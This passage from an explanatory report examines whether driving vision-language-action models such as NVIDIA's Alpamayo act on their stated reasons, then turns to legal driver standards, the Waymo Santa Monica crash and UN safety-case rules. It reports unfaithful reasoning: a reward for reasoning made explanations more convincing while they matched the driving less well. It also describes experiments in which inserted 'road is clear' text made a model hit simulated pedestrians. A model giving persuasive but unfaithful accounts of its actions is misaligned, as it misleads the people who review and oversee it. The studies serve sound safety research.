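| Kilometres between events, ignoring close encounters from behind | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The model with reasons stays closer to the human path and leaves the road less often. The paper's abstract also gives a 35% reduction in close encounters, but in its results 35% is the reduction in leaving the road. Close encounters fell by a quarter, from 4% to 3%. That difference is well within the margin of error and amounts to less than one scenario out of 75. The last row hardly changes.

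A second experiment, on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters, added the rewards one at a time.

| Training | Grade for reasoning | Agreement between words and path | Distance from the human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With the reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
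| With rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows the most worrying result in the paper. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for good reasoning, the grade for its explanations rose by 45%, but the explanations matched the driving less well, so a reviewer who read only the text would have thought the model had improved a lot.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. The first table is evidence of functional reasoning. Learning to write reasons could help a model drive simply because the labels draw its attention to important objects during training, even if the reasons it writes while driving have no effect. Gammelli and Pavone had people evaluate a leading driving model and found no consistent link between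 better reasoning and better paths. This criticism comes from inside NVIDIA, where Pavone directs research on autonomous vehicles. Their training method raised faithfulness by 4% over existing alignment training and by 18% over training on path errors.

### The later Alpamayo models

NVIDIA has since released two successors, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super, and renamed the original model Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 2 Super became available in August 2026 and has 34 billion parameters, while the other two have 10 billion each. NVIDIA (2026) reports that scores in its simulator rose from 0.73 for Alpamayo 1 to 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super. The last two scores have margins of error of about 0.1, so the gain between them is small. On a test of reasoning about unfamiliar scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

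Alpamayo 2 Super outputs a high-level action such as "yield" along with a path and a reason, and it can mark the part of the image that an answer refers to. NVIDIA argues that developers can criticise and validate the model's decisions by using these outputs to connect what it observed with what it did.

These models run in data centres, not in cars. Carmakers are supposed to use them to train smaller models that fit in a vehicle. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

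### Testing whether the reason produced the action

Suppose a model writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian, and the car stops. The sentence may have caused the stop, or the pedestrian may have caused both, or the car may have stopped for a red light while the sentence mentioned the pedestrian. Researchers use three tests to separate these possibilities:

1. Remove the pedestrian from the camera images, run the model again and check whether the car still stops.
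2. Leave the images alone and replace the sentence with one saying that the road is clear. If the plan depends on the written reasoning, the path should change.
3. Compare words and paths over many scenes, for instance by counting how often a model that writes "left" goes left.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the first test on three models. In 425 cases, they erased the object that the model had named as its reason from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections. The new reasoning no longer cited the missing object, but the path didn't always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped lorry. Without the lorry, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed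 about the same. These mismatches were found by inspecting individual cases, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues edited the text the model had written and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording can affect a language model's output, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved with the cameras blanked out.

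| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision changed to a different one | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. Replacing the text with meaningless filler also moved their paths more than changing the decision did. With ORION, a sentence recommending a different manoeuvre had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning, and more consistently than Alpamayo-R1, probably because of reinforcement learning. The released version of Alpamayo-R1 didn't receive this training, although the paper describes it.

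Manalu and colleagues call the link weak even in Alpamayo 1.5, because the altered decision moves the path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. That seems a harsh standard, since we wouldn't want a sentence to affect the path as much as the cameras do. The altered decision still moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

The clearest evidence on ORION comes from Nguyen and colleagues at Uber, who replaced the text while the models drove in the CARLA simulator. They first inserted a passage that ORION had written before braking at other moments, when the road was empty. This shortened the planned path in 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the passage's words into nonsense had nearly the same effect. Replacing the passage with the repeated word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect, to 0.85 metres. ORION's text therefore influences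 its driving, but evidently not through its meaning.

By contrast, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened Alpamayo 1.5's path, and text telling the model to accelerate lengthened it. When the researchers kept inserting a reason to brake for a non-existent car, the vehicle fell 20 metres behind its normal progress in under six seconds.

Nguyen and colleagues also put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Without that text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The model still stopped when another car blocked the lane. It follows its text when the obstacle is hard to see, but follows its cameras when the obstacle is obvious. CARLA's images differ from the real footage in Alpamayo's training data, which probably weakens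 the model's vision. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

Chembu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Alpamayo 1.5's path didn't change at all when they gave it contradictory rationales. But they tested only one scene, in which the right path may have been visually obvious, whereas the other two studies used many. On balance, the text does affect the path Alpamayo 1.5 takes, but how much depends heavily on the situation.

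### When words and path agree

The third test is the cheapest, because it needs no editing of images or text. It is also the easiest to misread.

Manalu and colleagues found that AutoVLA went in its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, just under half. Yet in the editing test, the meaning of the text had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5 than on AutoVLA. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, ORION likewise had the best overall agreement between words and speed, even though shuffled words worked just as well. A model can get high agreement without using its text, since the same red light can lead it both to write "stop" and to stop.

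Low agreement is also ambiguous. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on. But Alpamayo's text often describes a small nudge within the lane, and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left will still end up to the left of where it started. Some of the 84 apparent contradictions may be of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar problem with speed, where Alpamayo's text still called for slowing down when the car was already barely moving.

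A match between a model's stated reasons and the vehicle's path is weak evidence that the reasons are faithful. Suppose a reviewer thinks the reasons are equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and that faithful reasons match the path 98% of the time and unfaithful ones 93% of the time, which is about AutoVLA's rate. One match raises the probability of faithfulness from 50% to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.93), or 51%. A mismatch instead lowers it to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.07), or 22%. Mismatches are therefore worth looking for, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to monitor for them while the vehicle is driving.

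### Reasons that people supply

A reviewer may also want to know whether a model responds to reasons that people consider important. In CARE-Drive, Suryana and colleagues tested this with the cyclist ahead of the car and the double yellow lines. They gave a vision-language model images and facts about the scene and asked it to choose between overtaking and staying behind, once without further guidance and once with a list of human reasons, such as safety and fairness, in the instructions. They then varied the time until an oncoming car would arrive, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, and how urgent the trip was.

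Adding the reasons moved the model's decisions significantly towards the experts' recommendations. The model responded to some changes in the scene more than to others. The results are useful evidence that a model can take such reasons into account when researchers supply them. However, the researchers had selected the model and the prompting method partly for agreement with the experts, so good agreement is less surprising. The model chose between two options in words, so the test doesn't cover turning a decision into a path for the vehicle.

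*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny et al., 2024) presents CW-Net, a concept-wrapper network that explains a learned planner's behaviour with concepts people understand, instead of free text. When CW-Net ran on a real self-driving car, its explanations helped the person behind the wheel predict what the car would do and adjust their own behaviour. That is a more practical measure of success than how plausible an explanation sounds. It matters most when a human can still take over, and doesn't apply to a taxi with nobody inside.

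### Tracing a choice to past mistakes

Another way to explain an action is to find the training experiences that led to it. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this for an agent trained by reinforcement learning to drive a 232-metre loop in CARLA. This very simple agent represents its situation with seven coarse features, such as speed and position in the lane, and looks up a score for each of nine actions in a table. Each training step changes one entry in the table.

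Because the researchers had logged every step, they could delete some steps, replay the rest and calculate exactly what table would have resulted. They used this to study bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or touching the edge of the lane. The trained agent completed the loop from 33 of 40 starting positions. It completed the loop from none of them when the researchers either deleted all the bad experiences from the final part of training or kept the experiences but erased the penalties.

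They then found 47 decisions, made shortly before one of these weakened agents failed, where the original agent would have acted differently. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the original agent's choice. Deleting such a group, or erasing its penalties, changed the choice in all 47 cases, and in 46 the agent switched to the action the weakened agent had taken before failing. A single experience was enough in 25 cases.

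In one case, the agent preferred, by 6.14 points, braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead in the same state and left the road. Without that one experience, it would have preferred, by 1.49 points, to go straight.

Irfan and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the supposed cause and calculating the result, which makes it faithful in a way that a written sentence is not. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed a decision. However, the method depends on each experience affecting only a few entries in the table. In a neural network, every training example adjusts weights that the network uses in many other situations, and replaying the training of a model like Alpamayo for each disputed action would take an impractical amount of computation. The replay also doesn't account for how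 the agent would have explored differently without the experience.

### Useful leads and false trust

The best argument for stated reasons is that they can help a reviewer decide where to look for a fault. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck on an empty suburban road. A record of its speed would have shown only that it had stopped. The model's stated reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, which suggested that it was reacting to imaginary obstacles. The researchers confirmed the fault by replacing this text with an instruction to accelerate. The car then completed the route in all four trials, having failed all four before.

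The same episode illustrates a dilemma. When the text influences how the car drives, a false sentence can make the car stop for an imaginary animal or hit a real pedestrian. Removing that influence makes such errors less harmful, but the text then no longer explains the car's actions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false statements before they reach the path decoder, or limiting how far the text can influence safety-critical decisions. A safety filter that checks the path independently would be one such limit.

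The argument against stated reasons is that people will believe them without testing them experimentally. ORION's text contradicted itself in 14% of the samples that Nguyen and colleagues inspected, which might make an attentive reader suspicious. Alpamayo's reasons are short and almost never contradict themselves, so they are more persuasive. But when Chembu and colleagues asked Alpamayo 1.5 which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed, it answered 37% of the questions correctly, less than the 46% expected from guessing. They counted unreadable answers as wrong, so the model may understand somewhat more than this score suggests. The matched general-purpose model, which lacked this driving training, scored 71%.

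Stated reasons seem clearly useful to a developer who can rerun the model. A wrong one wastes an hour or two, but a right one may reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for. A court or an injured person usually can't rerun the model, so a fluent explanation is dangerous evidence for them. It should be given little weight unless the company can show that changing the factor it names changes the action.

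The smaller models that carmakers put in vehicles will need their own tests. Writing the reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needed for each plan, so developers have a strong incentive to leave it out. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using the large model's paths and reasons to evaluate the smaller ones. That may well reveal bad driving. But the large model isn't driving the car, so if it writes that the car braked for a cyclist, that may not be why the smaller model braked.

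## Comparison with a competent and careful driver

A court judges a human driver by comparing what she did with what a competent and careful driver would have done in her place. Regulators have begun to apply the same comparison to automated driving systems. It works even when nobody knows whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it actually chose its actions.

### The standard in law

British law already compares human drivers with a competent and careful driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. A court has to consider what the driver should have been aware of and anything else the driver knew.

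The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the standard to software. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles that aims for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent ...". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. A system could pass one of these tests and fail the other. The government took evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The statement can take effect only after ministers have consulted on it and laid it before Parliament.

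The new UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, has similar wording. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central principle of the January draft is that an ADS must pose no unreasonable danger and must drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". The regulation isn't yet binding. A United Nations (2026) notice issued on July 30 gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

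It doesn't prescribe a fixed test for the standard either. Manufacturers have to show that they meet it in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A July 2026 change to the draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the competent and careful driver a "general concept" and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, including how it allows for national differences. Manufacturers may compare the system with a reference driver, look at behaviour, or combine the two approaches, and the guidance doesn't favour either. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the guidance as due for adoption in March 2027.

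### A driver made of four numbers

An older regulation shows what a reference driver can look like. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the person behind the wheel attends to something else. It includes a simple model of a competent driver whose lane another car enters:

1. The clock starts when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane.
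2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver begins to brake.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the model driver is going 10 m/s faster than the car that cuts in. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver brakes, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres after that, so the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres. If the other car cuts in 25 metres ahead, a careful driver could have prevented the crash, and a system that hits it has driven worse than a careful driver would. At 15 metres the model driver crashes too, so a crash doesn't show that the system drove worse than a careful human.

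A system that started to brake after 0.35 seconds instead of 1.15 would need only 13 metres to stop. For gaps between 13 and 21 metres, the system could prevent a crash that the modelled human driver couldn't. People who want a stricter standard for machines think the manufacturer should be held responsible for crashes in that range.

The model is precise, but it leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. The simulated driver does nothing until the other car has begun to drift, whereas a good driver might have noticed a slow lorry ahead of that car and slowed down early. Regulation 157 offers a second model, in which the driver anticipates the risk and brakes gently before the situation becomes critical.

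### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo built its own reference driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". This imaginary person is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. To estimate its response time, analysts mark when another road user first does something unexpected and when the danger has become clear. NIEON responds later if the evidence builds up slowly. Waymo's researchers fitted this response-time model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

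NIEON is a demanding comparison, since no real driver always watches the right place. In 2022 Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested it on reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They put NIEON, and then Waymo's system, in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

| Result in the reconstructed crashes | NIEON | Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 62.5% | 75% |
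| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 84% | 93% |

The percentages in the first row would fit 10 and 12 crashes out of 16, so the lead may be only two crashes. The test also came from Waymo, whose system did better. It's decent evidence that Waymo's system responds at least as well as an attentive person once a conflict has begun. But both drivers entered each conflict at a given speed and position, so the test provides little evidence about whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly beforehand.

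### The collision in Santa Monica

That omission mattered on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of the crash. At about 8:30 a.m. the vehicle dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove north with nobody on board. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car on the side away from the Waymo vehicle, went round to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo vehicle, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries.

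According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post omits the response time and braking that Waymo assumed for the human.

Some arithmetic suggests the claim is plausible. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The human would have started braking 2 metres later, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. It isn't hard to believe that a computer reacts that much sooner than a person.

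But the same figures show how much the approach speed mattered. Constant braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, which here is 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so if the vehicle had passed the queue at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her.

| Driver | Speed as the girl appeared | Speed at impact |
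|---|---|---|
| Waymo vehicle, as reported | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, according to Waymo | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Waymo vehicle at the posted limit | 25 mph | Over 20 mph |
| Waymo vehicle, slower approach | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| Attentive human, slower approach | 13 mph | Roughly zero |

The last three rows are rough calculations that assume the girl came into view at the same distance and the vehicle took 0.4 seconds to respond. If it had taken 0.2 or 0.6 seconds instead, the speed at which the human could just stop would change by less than 1 mph.

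A person with slower reactions who drove past the queue at 13 mph would therefore have done about as well as the computer would have at 15 mph, and better than it did at 17 mph. In Waymo's comparison, the human approaches at the same speed as the vehicle, so the comparison can't show whether that speed was careful.

### Where the review begins

If the review begins when the girl came into view, the vehicle's action is easy to justify. It braked hard at once and, if Waymo's figures are right, hit her at a much lower speed than an attentive driver would have.

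If the comparison begins half a minute earlier, the vehicle's choice of speed also needs justifying. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the vehicle was probably speeding moments before. That is possible, but the NTSB's figures don't establish it. The vehicle had just turned a corner and may still have been accelerating. It probably started to brake about 9 metres past the end of the slower zone, and an acceleration of only 0.7 m/s² would have raised its speed from 15 to 17 mph over that distance. Newton also says the NTSB concluded that the vehicle wasn't reckless, but the preliminary account doesn't include that conclusion.

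The vehicle was travelling at 17 mph when it encountered the girl. This was 8 mph below the limit, which counts in its favour, but California law also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions. The conditions that morning included a school at drop-off time and a line of cars from which children might climb out. Many parents would say a careful driver passes such a queue at walking pace. Others would find 17 mph acceptable, and Regulation 157's four numbers don't help decide between these views.

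The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating how the vehicle drove before the impact. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28 into whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It expects to examine the system's intended behaviour in and around school zones, including its adherence to speed limits, and what the vehicle did after the impact. In its questions, which Waymo reproduced in its reply, the agency asks for video of the 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the vehicle's planned paths and its predictions of where others would go. At a steady 17 mph, a vehicle travels about 230 metres in 30 seconds.

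NHTSA also asks how often each vehicle has driven through a school zone and how often it has picked up or dropped off passengers in one. Those numbers are relevant to whether the fleet should have sent a car there at 8:30 on a school day at all, an earlier decision that a comparison of braking can't assess.

Under the sudden emergency doctrine in American negligence law, a court doesn't expect perfect judgement from someone who faces an unexpected danger, but the doctrine doesn't excuse earlier carelessness that helped to create the emergency. In the Santa Monica case, good braking would not excuse a careless approach speed. The review should therefore start at the last point where a careful driver might have chosen differently, which is probably when the vehicle turned the corner and the queue came into view.

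The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA opened its case as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child.

### The negligence argument

Philip Koopman, who helped extend the RSS distance formula, and the law professor William Widen want courts to treat a crash caused by an automated vehicle much as they would one caused by a human driver. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they propose asking in each case what an attentive and unimpaired human would have done to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If the computer driver did worse than that, it would be negligent and the manufacturer responsible. Otherwise,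 nobody would be liable for its driving.

Koopman and Widen base their case partly on fairness to victims. Drivers have long owed a legal duty of care, and a pedestrian shouldn't lose that protection because a company has replaced the driver with software. Someone who has driven for forty years without a crash is still liable if she runs a red light and injures a cyclist, and they see no reason to be more lenient with a fleet that has a good record.

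The other part is practical. In an ordinary US product liability claim, the injured person usually has to prove the product defective, often by showing that a safer design was available. With a learned driving policy, that could mean paying experts to study a network that its own engineers can't fully explain. Under a negligence standard, the girl in Santa Monica would need to show that a careful driver would have passed the queue more slowly and that this would have prevented her injury. Video, measurements and a speed record could be enough to prove both.

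This seems the best available standard for judging a particular action, but the result depends heavily on which human the court imagines. Waymo can propose a driver who is already doing 17 mph, and the girl's lawyer can propose one doing 13. A jury can choose between them, as juries do for human drivers, but a verdict three years later gives little guidance to an engineer who has to program the speed beforehand.

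### Should a machine have to do better?

Fatigue doesn't affect lidar, and a computer can monitor every side of the car at once. If a system can stop for a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead, it seems odd to excuse it for crashing because a human would have crashed too. On this view, the system should be compared with a competent machine, and a human standard fails to use the main advantage of automation.

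Negligence law already takes some account of a person's superior abilities. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of torts, a summary that many US courts consult, treats above-average skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances in judging a person's care. The British rule about what a driver actually knew works similarly. If a vehicle's lidar had detected a child's feet beneath a parked SUV half a second before anyone could have seen her face, a court could judge the system by what it had detected without inventing a new standard.

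A stricter standard requiring whatever the best machine could achieve would create two problems. The benchmark would move with every release. The Santa Monica vehicle ran Waymo's fifth-generation system, which would look negligent in hindsight if a later generation braked sooner. A standard that rises with each system's own abilities would also give manufacturers a reason to fit worse sensors. Regulators can avoid both problems by raising the minimum for everyone at announced dates, as they do with crash protection. Until they do, it makes more sense to judge a system by what it detected than by what an ideal system might have detected.

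### Judging by crash rates instead

People who care most about total harm would judge a fleet by how many people it injures per mile rather than compare it with a hypothetical driver. An industry paper from the BMW Group takes this approach, judging automated driving by a "positive risk balance" against average human performance.

The average driver is a lower standard than the careful driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. If human drivers cause 100 serious crashes over some distance, and careful driving would have prevented 40 of them, careful drivers would cause 60. A system that causes 75 over the same distance is a quarter safer than the average driver but worse than a careful one. It would meet BMW's test and fail the first test in the British Act. Under the UN guidance, manufacturers should select and interpret data on driver populations with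 care, which partly reflects this difficulty.

Waymo's vehicles would probably beat careful drivers, as well as average ones, on serious-injury crashes. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) gives the company's figure of 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers. It also reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether a 2025 software update stopped the vehicles from driving past school buses with their stop lights flashing, since most of the incidents seem to have happened after the update. A competent and careful driver would not pass a stopped school bus, even if no child steps out, but a count of serious injuries will usually miss this kind of failure.

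Crash rates are also little help in deciding how fast a car should pass a school queue. Slowing from 17 mph to 13 mph increases the time taken to pass 100 metres of parked cars from about 13 seconds to 17. Four extra seconds outside each school would hardly affect the fleet's service, but it might take years to find out whether the lower speed had reduced serious injuries.

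## Approving the whole system on a safety case

An authority that has to approve a driving system before it carries passengers has little or no crash record to consult. It can't wait until people are injured to find out whether the system passes school queues too fast. Many regulators therefore want the manufacturer to submit a safety case, which is an argument that the system as a whole poses no unreasonable risk.

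### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at night". The evidence might be 500 track tests in which the car stopped for a dummy. The argument is the reason to believe that a car that stops for a dummy on a dry track will also stop for someone in a dark coat in the rain. The argument is often the weakest part of the case, and a reviewer who checks only that the 500 tests took place will miss its flaws.

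Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company that runs a platform knows its dangers better than an inspector with a checklist, so the company must argue that it is safe, and the inspector looks for flaws in the argument. The same reasoning applies to a learned driving policy, because its maker holds the training data and the test results.

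But people who write their own safety case tend to look for evidence that they are right. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, which had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

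The best-known standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman was its main technical author. The voluntary standard lists many things that a safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no driving test and no maximum crash rate. Under the standard, companies also attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to their claims. If a company claims that its car leaves pedestrians at least a metre of room, the indicator might count how often the car leaves less. A count above the agreed limit means that the claim is false, even if the car has never hit anyone.

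### A small safety case for yielding to pedestrians

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its system yields to pedestrians at crossings without unreasonable risk, on city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night but not in snow. It might argue that the system can fail to yield in only a few ways, each rare enough. The car could fail to detect the person, wrongly predict that she will wait, plan to drive on anyway, brake too weakly, or drive itself in snow.

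| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Where single decisions enter |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects people near a crossing in time to stop | Detection rates on labelled recordings, split by light, weather and clothing | Each late detection, with its cause |
| It allows for a waiting person stepping out | Predicted probabilities compared with what people did over many crossings | Hardly at all, since one outcome can't show whether a probability was right |
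| Its plans leave room to stop | Simulated crossings, and the share of plans that an on-board check rejects | Expert review of sampled and flagged encounters |
| The vehicle stops as planned | Track tests on wet and dry roads | Planned and actual braking, compared stop by stop |
| It doesn't drive itself in snow | Tests of snow detection and of the safe stop that follows | Each time a car kept driving in snow |
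| These claims stay true in service | Near misses per million crossings | Investigation of each collision and near miss |

Expert review of single decisions matters most for the claim about plans. Suppose experts review 3,000 randomly chosen encounters with pedestrians at crossings and find the car's action justified in all of them. If a share p of all its actions in such encounters is unjustified, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)^3000, which is below 5% only when p is above about 1 in 1,000. A fleet with 100,000 such encounters a day could therefore still make up to 100 unjustified decisions a day. The review is decent evidence for the claim but can't support it alone.

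A single bad decision can be far more informative than 3,000 good ones if it reveals a way of failing that the argument left out. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. NTSB investigators found that the software was not designed to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The small case above also leaves out these pedestrians, because its main claim covers only crossings.

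### Regulation 185 and GTR 26

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted two sets of rules with the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the US, Canada and China but doesn't require members to accept each other's approvals. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the vote on Regulation 185, which was unanimous. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties as voting for GTR 26 and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia as abstaining.

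Regulation 185 should take effect on January 30, 2027, six months after the United Nations notice of July 30, unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object. GTR 26 has been in the UN's register since June 24, but that alone doesn't change any country's law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that decides it can't do so must notify the forum in writing and give the reason.

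Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to show that the company itself works safely. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, the manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers development, production and use. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. A car that performs well in tests could therefore still be refused approval because its maker has no dependable way of tracking known faults.

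In the safety case for the driving system itself, the manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD), identifies the hazards and argues that the remaining risk is below the "unreasonable" threshold. The draft also has some general rules about behaviour, none of which includes a number. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe.

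Even the basic terms are still under discussion. At a meeting in May, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users", and some other participants asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The definition affects every claim in a safety case that uses the term.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover millions of crossings cheaply, but the results mean little if the simulated pedestrians don't behave like real ones. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible. A June amendment to GTR 26, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also requires the manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. They can also check the results with confirmatory tests, which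 are among the topics of GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

Manufacturers' duties continue after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to NHTSA on the draft, describes three kinds of report: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The vehicle's data storage system (DSSAD) supports the investigations behind these reports. Manufacturers must use what they learn to revise their list of hazards, so the safety case should change as they gain experience with the fleet.

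### Why the rules have few pass or fail tests

In March, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

Fixed tests work well for brakes, because a brake that stops a car on a test track will stop it in much the same way on a similar road. Driving involves far more variation. With one pedestrian at one crossing, testers could vary her walking speed (five values), the distance at which she steps out (six), the light (four), her clothing (three) and the car's speed (five). That makes 1,800 tests, and adding a parked van would make more. If an authority publishes 20 of them, the manufacturer can train its model on those 20, and a pass is then little evidence of how the car would handle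 the other 1,780.

However, an authority without a pass mark may find it hard to refuse approval. Consumer Reports warns that, without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It also wants objective criteria for judging whether a system matches a competent and careful driver.

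British officials have found related gaps in the text. In October papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they point out that some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, and that the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent. Manufacturers need a clear definition because they have to report such occurrences promptly. The guidance on interpreting the rules is not due until about two months after Regulation 185 should take effect.

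A small number of secret tests would answer much of this criticism. An authority could read the safety case first, then test the system at, say, 20 unannounced crossings where the argument looks weak. The manufacturer couldn't train for these tests, and they could expose a bad system, though they couldn't prove that a system is good. The power to run confirmatory tests seems to allow this, but much depends on whether authorities have the staff and tracks to use it.

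### Japan's paper on end-to-end systems

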